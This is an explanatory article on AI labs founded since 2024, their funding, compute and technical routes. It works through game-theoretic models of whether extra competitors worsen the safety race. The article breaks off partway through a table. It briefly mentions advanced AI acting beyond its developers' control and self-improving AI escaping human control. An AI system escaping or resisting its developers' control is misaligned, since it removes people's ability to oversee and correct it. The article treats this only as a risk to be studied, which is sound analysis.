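# New frontier AI labs on different technical routes, and their effect on the AI race

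## The AI race and the labs that have joined it since 2024

The AI race is the competition among companies to build the most capable artificial intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead it. Each trains large general-purpose models, sells access to them and replaces them within months. Politicians also speak of an AI race between countries, above all the United States and China, but new firms can join only the race between companies.

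A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable in the world, or is credibly close to doing so. For some years the list of frontier developers looked settled, because start-ups seemed unable to raise enough money for such training. Since 2024, however, investors have put billions of dollars into new labs that aim for the frontier and often have no product yet. Most of these labs promise to get there by a technical route (a combination of learning method, data and model design) that the leading companies neglect.

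The arrival of these labs matters because of a long-standing worry that racing leaves companies short of time to make AI safe. Advanced AI can help a criminal plan an attack or, in the worst case, act in ways its developers can no longer stop. Developers can lower these risks by testing a model for dangerous abilities, correcting its behaviour, guarding it against theft and monitoring it after release, but much of this work takes time.

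### What leading is worth, and what it takes

The labs are competing partly for money. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors value each at hundreds of billions, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Customers that have built their software around one company's model have some reason to stay with it, so early sales tend to lead to later ones.

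The second prize in the race is faster AI research, which is harder to value. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they are trying to automate research and development. If they succeed, a better model will help its owner build the next one sooner, and a small lead could grow into a large one. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement and disagree about how far it would go. A company that expects it to go far will value a lead of a few months at much more than the sales from those months.

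Leading the AI race requires compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run their models. Advanced chips are so scarce and expensive that a long-term supply agreement can be worth as much to a lab as financial backing, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026). Radical Ventures says that compute typically takes well over half of a new lab's spending, and thinks that guaranteed access to it for several years is now harder to get than capital.

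Experienced researchers are scarce too. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 founders of new labs who came from Google DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs combined. Some researchers also move from new labs to established companies, because those companies can offer ten times the pay. A new lab therefore adds a competitor but, at least at first, doesn't increase the supply of experienced researchers.

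Safety work uses chips and researchers that could otherwise be used to train the next model or make it better at tasks such as writing code. It also takes time, and the pressure to hurry depends a good deal on how close the nearest competitor is, or seems to be. If a company finishes training a model in March and its closest rival will finish in April, six weeks of testing would let the rival launch first. With a six-month lead, the company could do the same testing and still launch first.

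Some safety work pays for itself. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell. The problem arises with safety investment in a narrower sense, meaning money, staff, compute or time that makes a system less likely to cause harm but slows development.

### A game with two firms

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a simple picture of this pressure. Two equally able firms, A and B, must each decide how to develop their next model without knowing the other's choice. A careful firm completes its tests and repairs before release, and a fast firm skips many of them.

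Suppose the whole market is worth 10 points. If both firms make the same choice, they deploy at the same time and take 5 points each. If only one goes fast, it deploys first and takes 8 points, leaving 2 for the other. The fast firm's 3-point gain over an even split is its first-mover advantage, the extra market share or power that comes from deploying first.

Going fast also makes an accident more likely, and an accident at one firm hurts both, because customers and regulators lose trust in the whole industry. Suppose each firm that goes fast lowers both firms' payoffs by 2 points of expected damage (the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do them). The table below shows the resulting payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

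| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A is fast** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 5 points from being careful and 6 from going fast (8 minus 2 for its own haste). If B goes fast, A gets 0 points from being careful (2 minus 2 for B's haste) and 1 from going fast (5 minus 2 for each lab's haste). A therefore gets one more point by going fast, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go fast and each ends with 1 point.

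That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one firm alone switched to being careful, it would fall from 1 point to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium, because either firm can gain a point by speeding up when both are careful, and so can the careful firm when only one is.

Yet both firms would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 5. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety to keep up, though all would prefer that none did. It can happen even if neither firm is reckless or mistaken.

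The result depends on two numbers, the first-mover advantage (*g*) and the expected damage that one fast firm does to each of the two firms (*d*). A firm that switches from careful to fast changes its own payoff by *g* − *d*, whatever its rival does. If both firms switch, each loses 2*d*. There is therefore a race to the bottom whenever *d* is above zero but smaller than *g*. In the table, *g* is 3 and *d* is 2. If *d* were 4, the race would disappear, because a firm that went fast against a careful rival would get 4 points instead of 5, and care would also be the better reply to a fast rival.

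Firms' beliefs about danger therefore matter as much as greed. A firm that thinks accidents are unlikely will assume a low *d* and go fast, which may leave a more worried rival behind. If an outside rule fined each firm 2 points for going fast, the 6 in the table would become 4 and the 1 would become −1. Being careful would then be the better choice in every case. A promise without a penalty would not achieve this, because each firm would still gain a point by breaking it.

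The table's payoffs leave out harm to people outside the industry, which is the main reason anyone else should care about the game. Real developers also choose how much safety work to do, and they choose again with every model, which gives them some chance to reward each other's restraint. There are also more than two developers. The two-firm table doesn't show whether a third might increase the pressure to race by threatening to overtake whoever slows down, or reduce it because coming first is worth less when three firms share the market.

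### The new labs

The new labs are entrants, meaning developers that join the race after others have started. OpenAI and Anthropic were once entrants too, but are now incumbents, meaning developers already at the frontier when a new entrant arrives. Investors in the new labs often cite these two companies as proof that a small team can reach the frontier.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set the pattern for the current wave of new labs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Investors valued it at $5 billion by September, as Fortune (2025) reported, and at $32 billion within a year of its first large funding round, although it had no revenue. Its founding statement lists a single product, a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people but does not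 endanger them.

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 such labs, which have raised over $40 billion since then. The firm has an interest in the subject, since it has invested in several new labs and ends its survey by inviting founders to get in touch, though its published list of holdings includes none of the eight labs below. It also defines the group broadly. Only about $15 billion of investment went to new labs that pursue general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. That is about 4% of the nearly $400 billion the leading labs have raised, but it is more than the $5.3 billion OpenAI and Anthropic together raised in the seven years before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

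The table shows the position of eight of these labs as of December 2026. A dash means the entry has no reliable source.

| Lab | Founded | Main founders | Money raised | Latest valuation | Technical route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | About $8 billion (counts differ) | $32 billion, before Nvidia's 2026 investment | A new learning method, still secret |
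| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati | Over $2 billion | $10 billion before its June 2025 round; in talks at $40 billion | Open-weight models that users can customise |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin | About $4.6 billion | $25 billion before its March 2026 round | Open-weight models and reinforcement learning |
| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | Yann LeCun | About $1 billion | — | Models that predict how the world changes |
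| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | David Silver | $1.1 billion | — | Systems that learn from their own experience |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean | First round not closed at last report | — | Automated research, at first using others' models |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | Ben Spector, Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | At least $1 billion | $6 billion | Training with less data and compute |
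| Mirendil | — | Former Anthropic researchers | — | — | AI that carries out research |

In the last column, "open weights" means a model's trained parameters, released so that anyone can run or modify the model. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with rewards for success.

The figures for Reflection, AMI, Ineffable and Discovery Loop come from FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that thinks these labs are a poor bet. In *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, Stanciuc (2026) reported a $1 billion round in October, led by the investors Index and Lux, at four times the company's January valuation.

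SSI's total is the most doubtful number in the table. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in SSI, and neither company disclosed its size. Reuters put it at $5 billion, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*, and Bloomberg reported the same figure. CTech adds that SSI had already raised around $7 billion, which would bring the total to $12 billion. FutureSearch counts only about $3 billion before the deal, which gives the table's total of $8 billion. A month after the deal, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) still put the company's total at $7 billion. FutureSearch's lower count seems more likely, because the early rounds on public record add up to far less than $7 billion.

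Thinking Machines' best-known valuation comes from a deal that may not have closed. Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised close to $2 billion in June 2025 (Bloomberg, *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation*, 2025). In September 2026 the company was in talks to raise another $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more, with about half the money coming from Nvidia. The news came from Andreessen Horowitz, one of its backers, which had been briefing its own investors (Dina, *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, 2026). On 6 November the Russian business press described the round as still in preparation (Стаценко, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*). By then a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta.

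The six labs with known funding totals have raised nearly $18 billion combined, more than the $15 billion that Radical Ventures gives for all new labs pursuing general intelligence. Its survey is undated but probably predates Nvidia's investment in SSI. The labs are raising money so fast that any such total will be out of date within a few months.

The labs use it in very different ways. SSI employs around 50 people. In July it said publicly that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's money would multiply its compute by ten within a year. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) singled out this statement as the important part of the announcement. Reflection has about 230 staff and owns little hardware. According to FutureSearch, it rents computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, under a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice.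 Nvidia announced that Thinking Machines has arranged for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next systems, with the first due early in 2027. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and OpenAI's own building programme is heading towards ten gigawatts.

Two of the eight have released general-purpose models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced an open-weight model of the same name in July, and Reflection followed with one called Beam 1.0 in October. Inkling is a transformer, like the leading companies' models, so a new lab may differ from those companies more in how it distributes a model than in how it builds one. AMI and Ineffable reject much more of the standard approach. Discovery Loop may not be a rival in the ordinary sense, since FutureSearch expects it to use the leading companies' models before it trains any large ones itself.

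The new labs also have financial ties to the established industry. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Thinking Machines and Ineffable, and such labs use the money to buy its chips, an arrangement critics call circular. Google, itself a frontier developer, is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and holds a stake in Ineffable. Nvidia gains from having more customers whether or not any of them wins the race, and Google's stakes would offset some of its losses if either lab succeeded at its expense.

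SSI's founders say that they will advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that their business model shields the work from short-term commercial pressure. In terms of the two-firm game, they claim that SSI doesn't have to choose between being careful and being fast. SSI sells no product, so it has no launch date to meet, but it still has investors who paid for a result. Its secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how it divides its effort between safety and speed.

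### Three views of their effect

People who think about the new labs hold one of three broad views.

- **More danger.** Each new developer is one more rival that may cut safety, and it gives all the others less time in which they can afford to be careful.
- **Less danger.** Labs on different technical routes spread the world's bets, so that a flaw in one method need not appear in every advanced system, and one of them may find a method that is easier to make safe.
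- **Little change.** The new labs have too little compute, money and staff to reach the frontier before the incumbents have decided the race, so the incumbents have no reason to alter their pace or their safety work on the newcomers' account.

Four questions divide them.

- Will any new lab come close enough to the frontier for the incumbents to change their plans?
- When a serious competitor does arrive, do developers spend less on safety, or does a more crowded field make coming first less valuable?
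- How high is the technological correlation between different routes, meaning how far are the resulting systems safe or unsafe together?
- Can a larger number of developers still agree on a common rule, a limit on speed that binds all of them equally?

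## The case that each new developer makes the race more dangerous

The main argument that new developers make the race less safe is that they can shorten the leader's lead, which the leader could have used for testing. If a developer is six months ahead and a new lab moves to within two months of it, the leader loses four months of possible testing, even though its own model is no more dangerous than before. The loss is the same whether the new lab is careful or reckless. The lead shrinks only if the new lab gets closer than the leader's nearest existing rival.

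New labs also bid against the incumbents for researchers and chips, which makes testing more expensive. Few people have experience making frontier models safe, and every new lab that wants a safety team has to hire some of them, so each team has fewer experts. This part of the argument is weaker, because shortages also slow down training. For example, a researcher who leaves OpenAI to start a company stops working on OpenAI's models. Bidding wars harm safety on balance only if companies that run short of staff and chips cut testing before they cut training. Companies in a race have some reason to do this, since a weaker model loses customers at once, while a skipped test may never cause visible harm.

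More rivals also make restraint look futile, because a company that pauses alone falls behind without stopping anyone else. Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to halt development if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026) quotes the company's warning in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

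By September, people at other companies were saying much the same. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

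Companies that want to go faster have a reason to blame their rivals, so these statements are weak evidence that restraint is futile. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, points out that OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which would have bound its rivals too. Bessent was also talking about China, and Anthropic about competitors already "blazing ahead". A new lab makes restraint seem more futile only once the incumbents take it seriously.

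### Founders who enter for safety's sake

Several of the best-known AI companies exist because their founders were afraid of AI. OpenAI's founders launched it in 2015 to benefit humanity as a whole. "We want AI to be widespread," Elon Musk, one of its first two chairmen, said in an interview reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* Former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk, who had left OpenAI by then, announced another rival in 2023, and Sutskever started SSI a year later. Such founders can argue that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to do it. Their critics reply that the older companies keep racing, so each new company founded in the name of safety adds another competitor.

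Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this charge more harshly than anyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Markowitz's *Will AI save us or destroy us?* quotes him as saying that on the day OpenAI launched, he "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive". He thinks good intentions at a particular lab change little. In Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he calls some of Anthropic's employees "noticeably better than the pack" but adds, "None of this makes a difference."

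Yudkowsky's remark about the "huge negative impact of OpenAI's launch" set off an online debate, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, in which one participant explained how the harm might have happened. OpenAI's arrival made two leading labs instead of one, and "it's a lot harder to coordinate two than one". Other companies then learned from its published research which methods worked and that money could be made from them, which drew in more competitors. The same participant conceded that more labs would plausibly have appeared anyway, and another thought the race had been out of control for a long time. The best reply to the charge is that if a rival was coming anyway, OpenAI's founders are to blame only for bringing it forward.

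Critics have made this charge against nearly every new lab. When Musk announced his second AI lab, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up Musk's approach in *AI #8*: if the first "hopelessly backfires and plausibly dooms the planet, try, try again". In the discussion *Ilya Sutskever created a new AGI startup*, one reader called SSI's promise to advance as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead "the galaxy-brained plan of literally every single AI safety company of note". Another asked how a smaller team with fewer resources could overtake three companies that had a head start while also doing more safety work. Any lab that hopes to protect the world by building the first superintelligence safely has to race the others to build it.

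Some of the critics work, or used to work, at the labs they criticize. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", Axios reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger believes the company is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

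In November, a day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led an open letter against it. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's xAI who now runs his own AI company. They agree that Anthropic's safety branding is misleading, but they are unlikely to all think that the world has too many AI developers.

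### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a mathematical model of the worry about extra racers. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the outcome depends on four quantities.

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely.
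- Chosen safety (*s*) runs from 0, no precautions at all, to 1, complete safety.
- The score is *c* − *s*, so each unit of safety costs a team one unit of score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- Enmity (*e*) is how bad it is for a team if another team wins, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* points if another team's AI works, and nothing if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

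The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. A team gains one point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 0.5, the worst team can beat the best one this way. If μ is 5, the best teams are so far ahead that the worst can't catch up even by dropping every precaution.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can accept defeat and expect (1 − *e*)*s* points. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would also be just below *s* − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good as overtaking when

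(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's expected payoff equals its safety level, *s*, so it chooses the highest *s* that still lets it win. This is *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is the level of enmity, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, and more enmity makes it less safe.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.5 and two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.4 points it would get by accepting defeat.

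If three more teams join, with capabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. The team at 0.7 causes the whole increase, because the other two are too far behind to affect anyone's choice. If all three newcomers had been below 0.5, the chance of disaster would have stayed at 40%.

Adding teams shrinks the average lead, though an entrant far ahead of everyone else can widen it. If μ is 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With enmity still at 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42% for two teams, 53% for three, 61% for four and 67% for five, so each extra team adds less danger than the one before.

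The derivation also strengthens the case against safety-minded founders. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the inequality above concerns the runner-up's decision, so the runner-up's enmity is what limits the leader's safety. A founder who didn't mind who won would have an enmity of 0 and put no pressure on the leader. People who start a lab because they distrust the existing ones think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a disaster, so they have high enmity. A leader with such a rival close behind can maintain very little safety.

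Lower enmity helps everyone. Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce it, a pledge by all the developers to give away part of any enormous profits, so that losing the race would be less bad. If the winner had to donate half the prize to causes that every team valued as highly as its own profits, effective enmity would halve, and the leader in the five-team example would choose a safety of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

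### When extra teams help

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table below uses their formulas, with enmity set to 0.5. Each cell shows the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

| Weight of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
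|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% → 60% | 56% → 72% | 42% → 67% |
| 2 | 0% → 20% | 19% → 44% | 23% → 45% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 3% → 1% | 10% → 22% |

Extra teams raise the danger when capabilities are public, no matter how much skill matters. If teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, extra teams still raise the danger, unless skill matters so much that every team would choose complete safety anyway, in which case they have no effect.

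The exception is in the middle column. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk as the field grows. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses complete safety when there are two teams, and half that when there are five. But only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Once skill carries enough weight, the lower chance of a weak winner outweighs the added risk-taking. At the same enmity, three teams become safer than two when μ passes about 2.7, where the chance of disaster is about 10%, and five become safer than two at about 3.8, where it is about 5%. Extra teams therefore help only where the race is already fairly safe.

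It is hard to say where AI falls on this scale, because nobody has measured how much skipping safety work speeds up a developer compared with having better researchers and more chips. The model shows whether the danger rises or falls under given conditions, but its percentages are not forecasts.

### What rivals know about each other

The table also shows, surprisingly, that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 19% if each knows its own and 23% if each knows everyone's. A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome, but if it learns that a rival is just behind, it knows that a small cut could decide the race.

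Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but the order of the other two varies. In the top row, where skill matters little, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception, which they find when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

In their model even the smallest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They study two states that are racing to build a dangerous military technology, and they give each a chance of winning that depends on both scores, *k*₁ and *k*₂:

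chance that state 1 wins = exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead matters. With a score advantage of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches that of the older model.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners. Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. If rivals discover that they are close, both cut safety sharply. If they discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little to gain from taking risks and the leader can be careful. In a highly decisive race, the harm from close contests outweighs the calming effect of wide gaps, so public knowledge adds to the danger. In a less decisive race, the calming effect is larger, so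 the race is safer if capabilities are public than if each state knows only its own. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' high-enmity simulation, the effect of public knowledge reverses at an *m* of 6.

They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States could see that it was narrowly behind, and it launched its own satellite less than four months later. The race for long-range missiles went differently because the Soviet Union kept its true numbers secret. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. It might have felt less need to rush if it had known the real gap. These cases fit the theory but don't test it, and building missiles quickly isn't the same as building them unsafely.

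The new labs differ in how much they reveal. Thinking Machines and Reflection release models that anyone can run, so an incumbent can measure how far behind those labs are. If the gap is wide, the incumbent has no reason to hurry because of them. SSI keeps its method secret, so its rivals have to guess how close it is. A secretive lab could therefore frighten incumbents into cutting corners even if it is far behind, as the Soviet Union frightened the United States.

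Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search through many ideas to find one that works. By that reasoning, a new lab that trains a larger transformer joins a decisive race, where a narrow gap is most dangerous. For a lab that tries an untested learning method, success depends more on luck, which makes developers in their model more careful. The model has only two competitors, however, so it can't show what happens when a third arrives.

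### What the models leave out

In both models, as in the two-firm game, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't take more precautions after an accident. Letting teams choose repeatedly can reverse the basic argument about narrow leads. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, finds that when two states are bitter enemies, the one slightly behind may gamble on an unsafe version to get ahead. If it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, and the shared risk falls.

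All the teams in the model also use the same technology, in that each gives up the same amount of speed for a unit of safety. The model therefore leaves out any lab whose method is easier to make safe, which could be both fast and careful. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. That advice would favour some new labs over others, and it does not rule out a careful entrant raising standards across the industry.

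In the model, the number of teams is fixed from the start and every team's capability is drawn from the same range, so a third team is as likely to lead as either of the other two. Most of the new labs have raised so much less money than the leading companies that they probably belong near the bottom of the range, where an extra team changes nothing. The model's average effect of an extra competitor is therefore too high for them, though it may be about right for the rare entrant that starts with as much money and talent as an incumbent. Because the number of teams is fixed, the model also can't show incumbents speeding up to discourage newcomers, which is closer to the questions economists took up in 2026.

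The last two assumptions are that the race has a single winner and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The second makes a crowded race look safer than it is, because a developer in fourth place can also release something dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by making the risk of disaster depend on the loser's precautions too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions and is more tempted to rely on the other's. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability, each chooses 55% as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. The exception is a race that was safe enough to leave some slack.

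*Racing to the Precipice* may overstate the danger of a crowded race because it assumes a single prize. The winner gets 1 point and every loser gets 1 − *e*, so coming first is worth just as much among five teams as between two. In a market that several companies share, the reward could shrink with each newcomer.

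## The case that labs on different technical routes reduce the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that every team builds the same kind of system, so a new team only adds competition. Supporters of the new labs reply that a lab with a different method also makes the world less dependent on a single approach. Some add that careful newcomers can raise standards at other companies, and that a larger field stops any one company from becoming too powerful.

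### More methods, more chances of a safe one

Nobody knows which technical route will lead to AI that is both highly capable and safe, so relying on a single route is risky. Suppose each route has a 60% chance of producing a safe system. If all labs take the same route, there is a 40% chance that none of them produces one. If two labs take unrelated routes, the chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, and with three labs it is about 6%. For this to help, people must also be able to tell which system is safe and use it instead of the others.

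Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, concluded that without outside encouragement, competing firms choose research projects that are too alike. In their model, two firms each pick one project. The more similar the projects are, the more often they succeed or fail together, but an unusual project costs more or is less likely to succeed. The firm with the best result takes the whole prize, and only that result is worth anything to society, because nobody needs a second-best way of doing the same thing.

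Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100. The familiar method works 50% of the time and an untried one works 30% of the time, independently of the first. If both labs use the familiar method, they succeed or fail together and split any prize, so each expects 25. A lab that switched to the untried method would win alone 15% of the time and share the prize another 15% of the time. It would expect only 22.5, so it keeps using the familiar method.

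Yet switching would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 50% to 65%. The gain would go to the other lab, whose expected winnings would rise from 25 to 42.5 because it would share the prize less often. Economists call this a positive externality, a benefit to others that the decision-maker has no reason to count. So a lab on an unusual route can be worth more to society than to its owners.

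The result holds only if the untried method is less likely to work. If it also worked half the time, a lab that switched would expect 37.5 instead of 25, so it would need no encouragement to switch. Other models give different results. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also studied a winner-takes-all contest, and found that correlation in itself makes no difference to firms or society.

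Dasgupta and Maskin fix the number of firms at two, so they don't show that a third would try something new. By their reasoning, it might well copy the others. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) is more relevant to the effect of adding a firm. In its model, a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the amount of duplicated research, which suggests that an extra firm would increase both.

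Cost also affects which routes firms neglect. In the model of *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), two rival firms both pay for the cheapest projects, neither pays for the most expensive, and only one pays for each project in between. New labs have much less money than the incumbents, so if the incumbents neglect a route because it costs too much, a new lab would struggle to fund it. If the incumbents neglect a cheap route, they presumably think it won't work, and a new lab that tries it is betting that they are wrong.

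Researchers crowd into the same problems as well as the same methods. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) gives a simple example with two researchers and two problems, here valued at 150 and 100. One researcher alone solves either problem half the time, and two working on the same problem solve it 75% of the time. If both choose the more valuable problem, they produce 112.5 on average and get 56.25 each. If they split up, they would produce 125 on average, but the one with the lesser problem would get only 50, so neither switches to it.

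Hopenhayn and Squintani hold the number of researchers fixed, which suits AI because experienced people are scarce. They say they are not studying different approaches to one problem, so their result doesn't explain why labs train similar models. It may help explain why so many labs work on the most profitable uses of AI, such as writing code, and fewer work on problems that pay less.

Research-portfolio theory only partly supports the case for the new labs. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that a winner-takes-all prize makes rivals move faster than is best for society and, in many cases, take too much risk. A lab on a new route would make the race less uniform but would not slow it.

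The theory also counts only the best result. That is reasonable for most inventions, because an inferior drug or engine does little harm if people can ignore it. But an unsafe AI system can do great harm even if a safe one exists.

### Shared flaws and the pressure to deploy early

When rivals copy one method, their systems are likely to have the same weaknesses. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that banks, hospitals and government agencies increasingly depend on a small number of AI models, so a single security hole could expose many of them at once. It also argues that similarity makes firms more likely to release their systems too early.

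The paper's model always has two firms. "Entry" means deploying a system early, not founding a company, so the model compares rivals on similar routes with rivals on different ones and does not cover the arrival of a third firm.

Each firm has a system that may be unsafe, and chooses whether to deploy it in the first of two periods or wait. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as the firm deploys it, and the firm then pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. A firm that waits tests its system in the first period. In the simplest version the tests are perfect, so the firm deploys in the second period only if its system is safe.

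Five quantities determine what the firms do.

- λ is the chance that a firm's system is unsafe.
- ρ is the technological correlation, from 0 for independent routes to 1 for identical ones.
- *L* is the firm's liability, the amount an accident costs it.
- *k* is the market share that a firm keeps if it deploys first and its rival joins later. It lies between ½ and 1.
- δ is the weight of second-period profits compared with first-period profits.

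A firm that deploys early and alone expects (1 − λ) − λ*L* in the first period. If λ is 0.4 and *L* is 2, this is 0.6 − 0.8, a loss of 0.2. If both firms deploy early, they split the market and the liability, so each loses 0.1. A firm might accept the loss in order to start the second period with a larger market share. With perfect testing, the expected gain from deploying first is

*E*ₚ = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½).

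The term 1 − λ is the chance that the firm's own system is safe. The next term, 1 − λ + ρλ, is the chance that the rival's system is also safe, given that the firm's own is. The last term is the extra market share. The firm gains from the early start only if both systems are safe, because if the rival's system is unsafe, the firm will have the second-period market to itself anyway. Similar routes make it more likely that both systems are safe, which increases the gain from going first.

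If δ is 1 and *k* is 0.75, the gain is 0.09 with independent routes and 0.15 with identical ones. The table shows what a firm expects over both periods.

| Routes | The firm's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Wait | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Independent | Deploy early | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Identical | Wait | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Identical | Deploy early | 0.25 | 0.20 |

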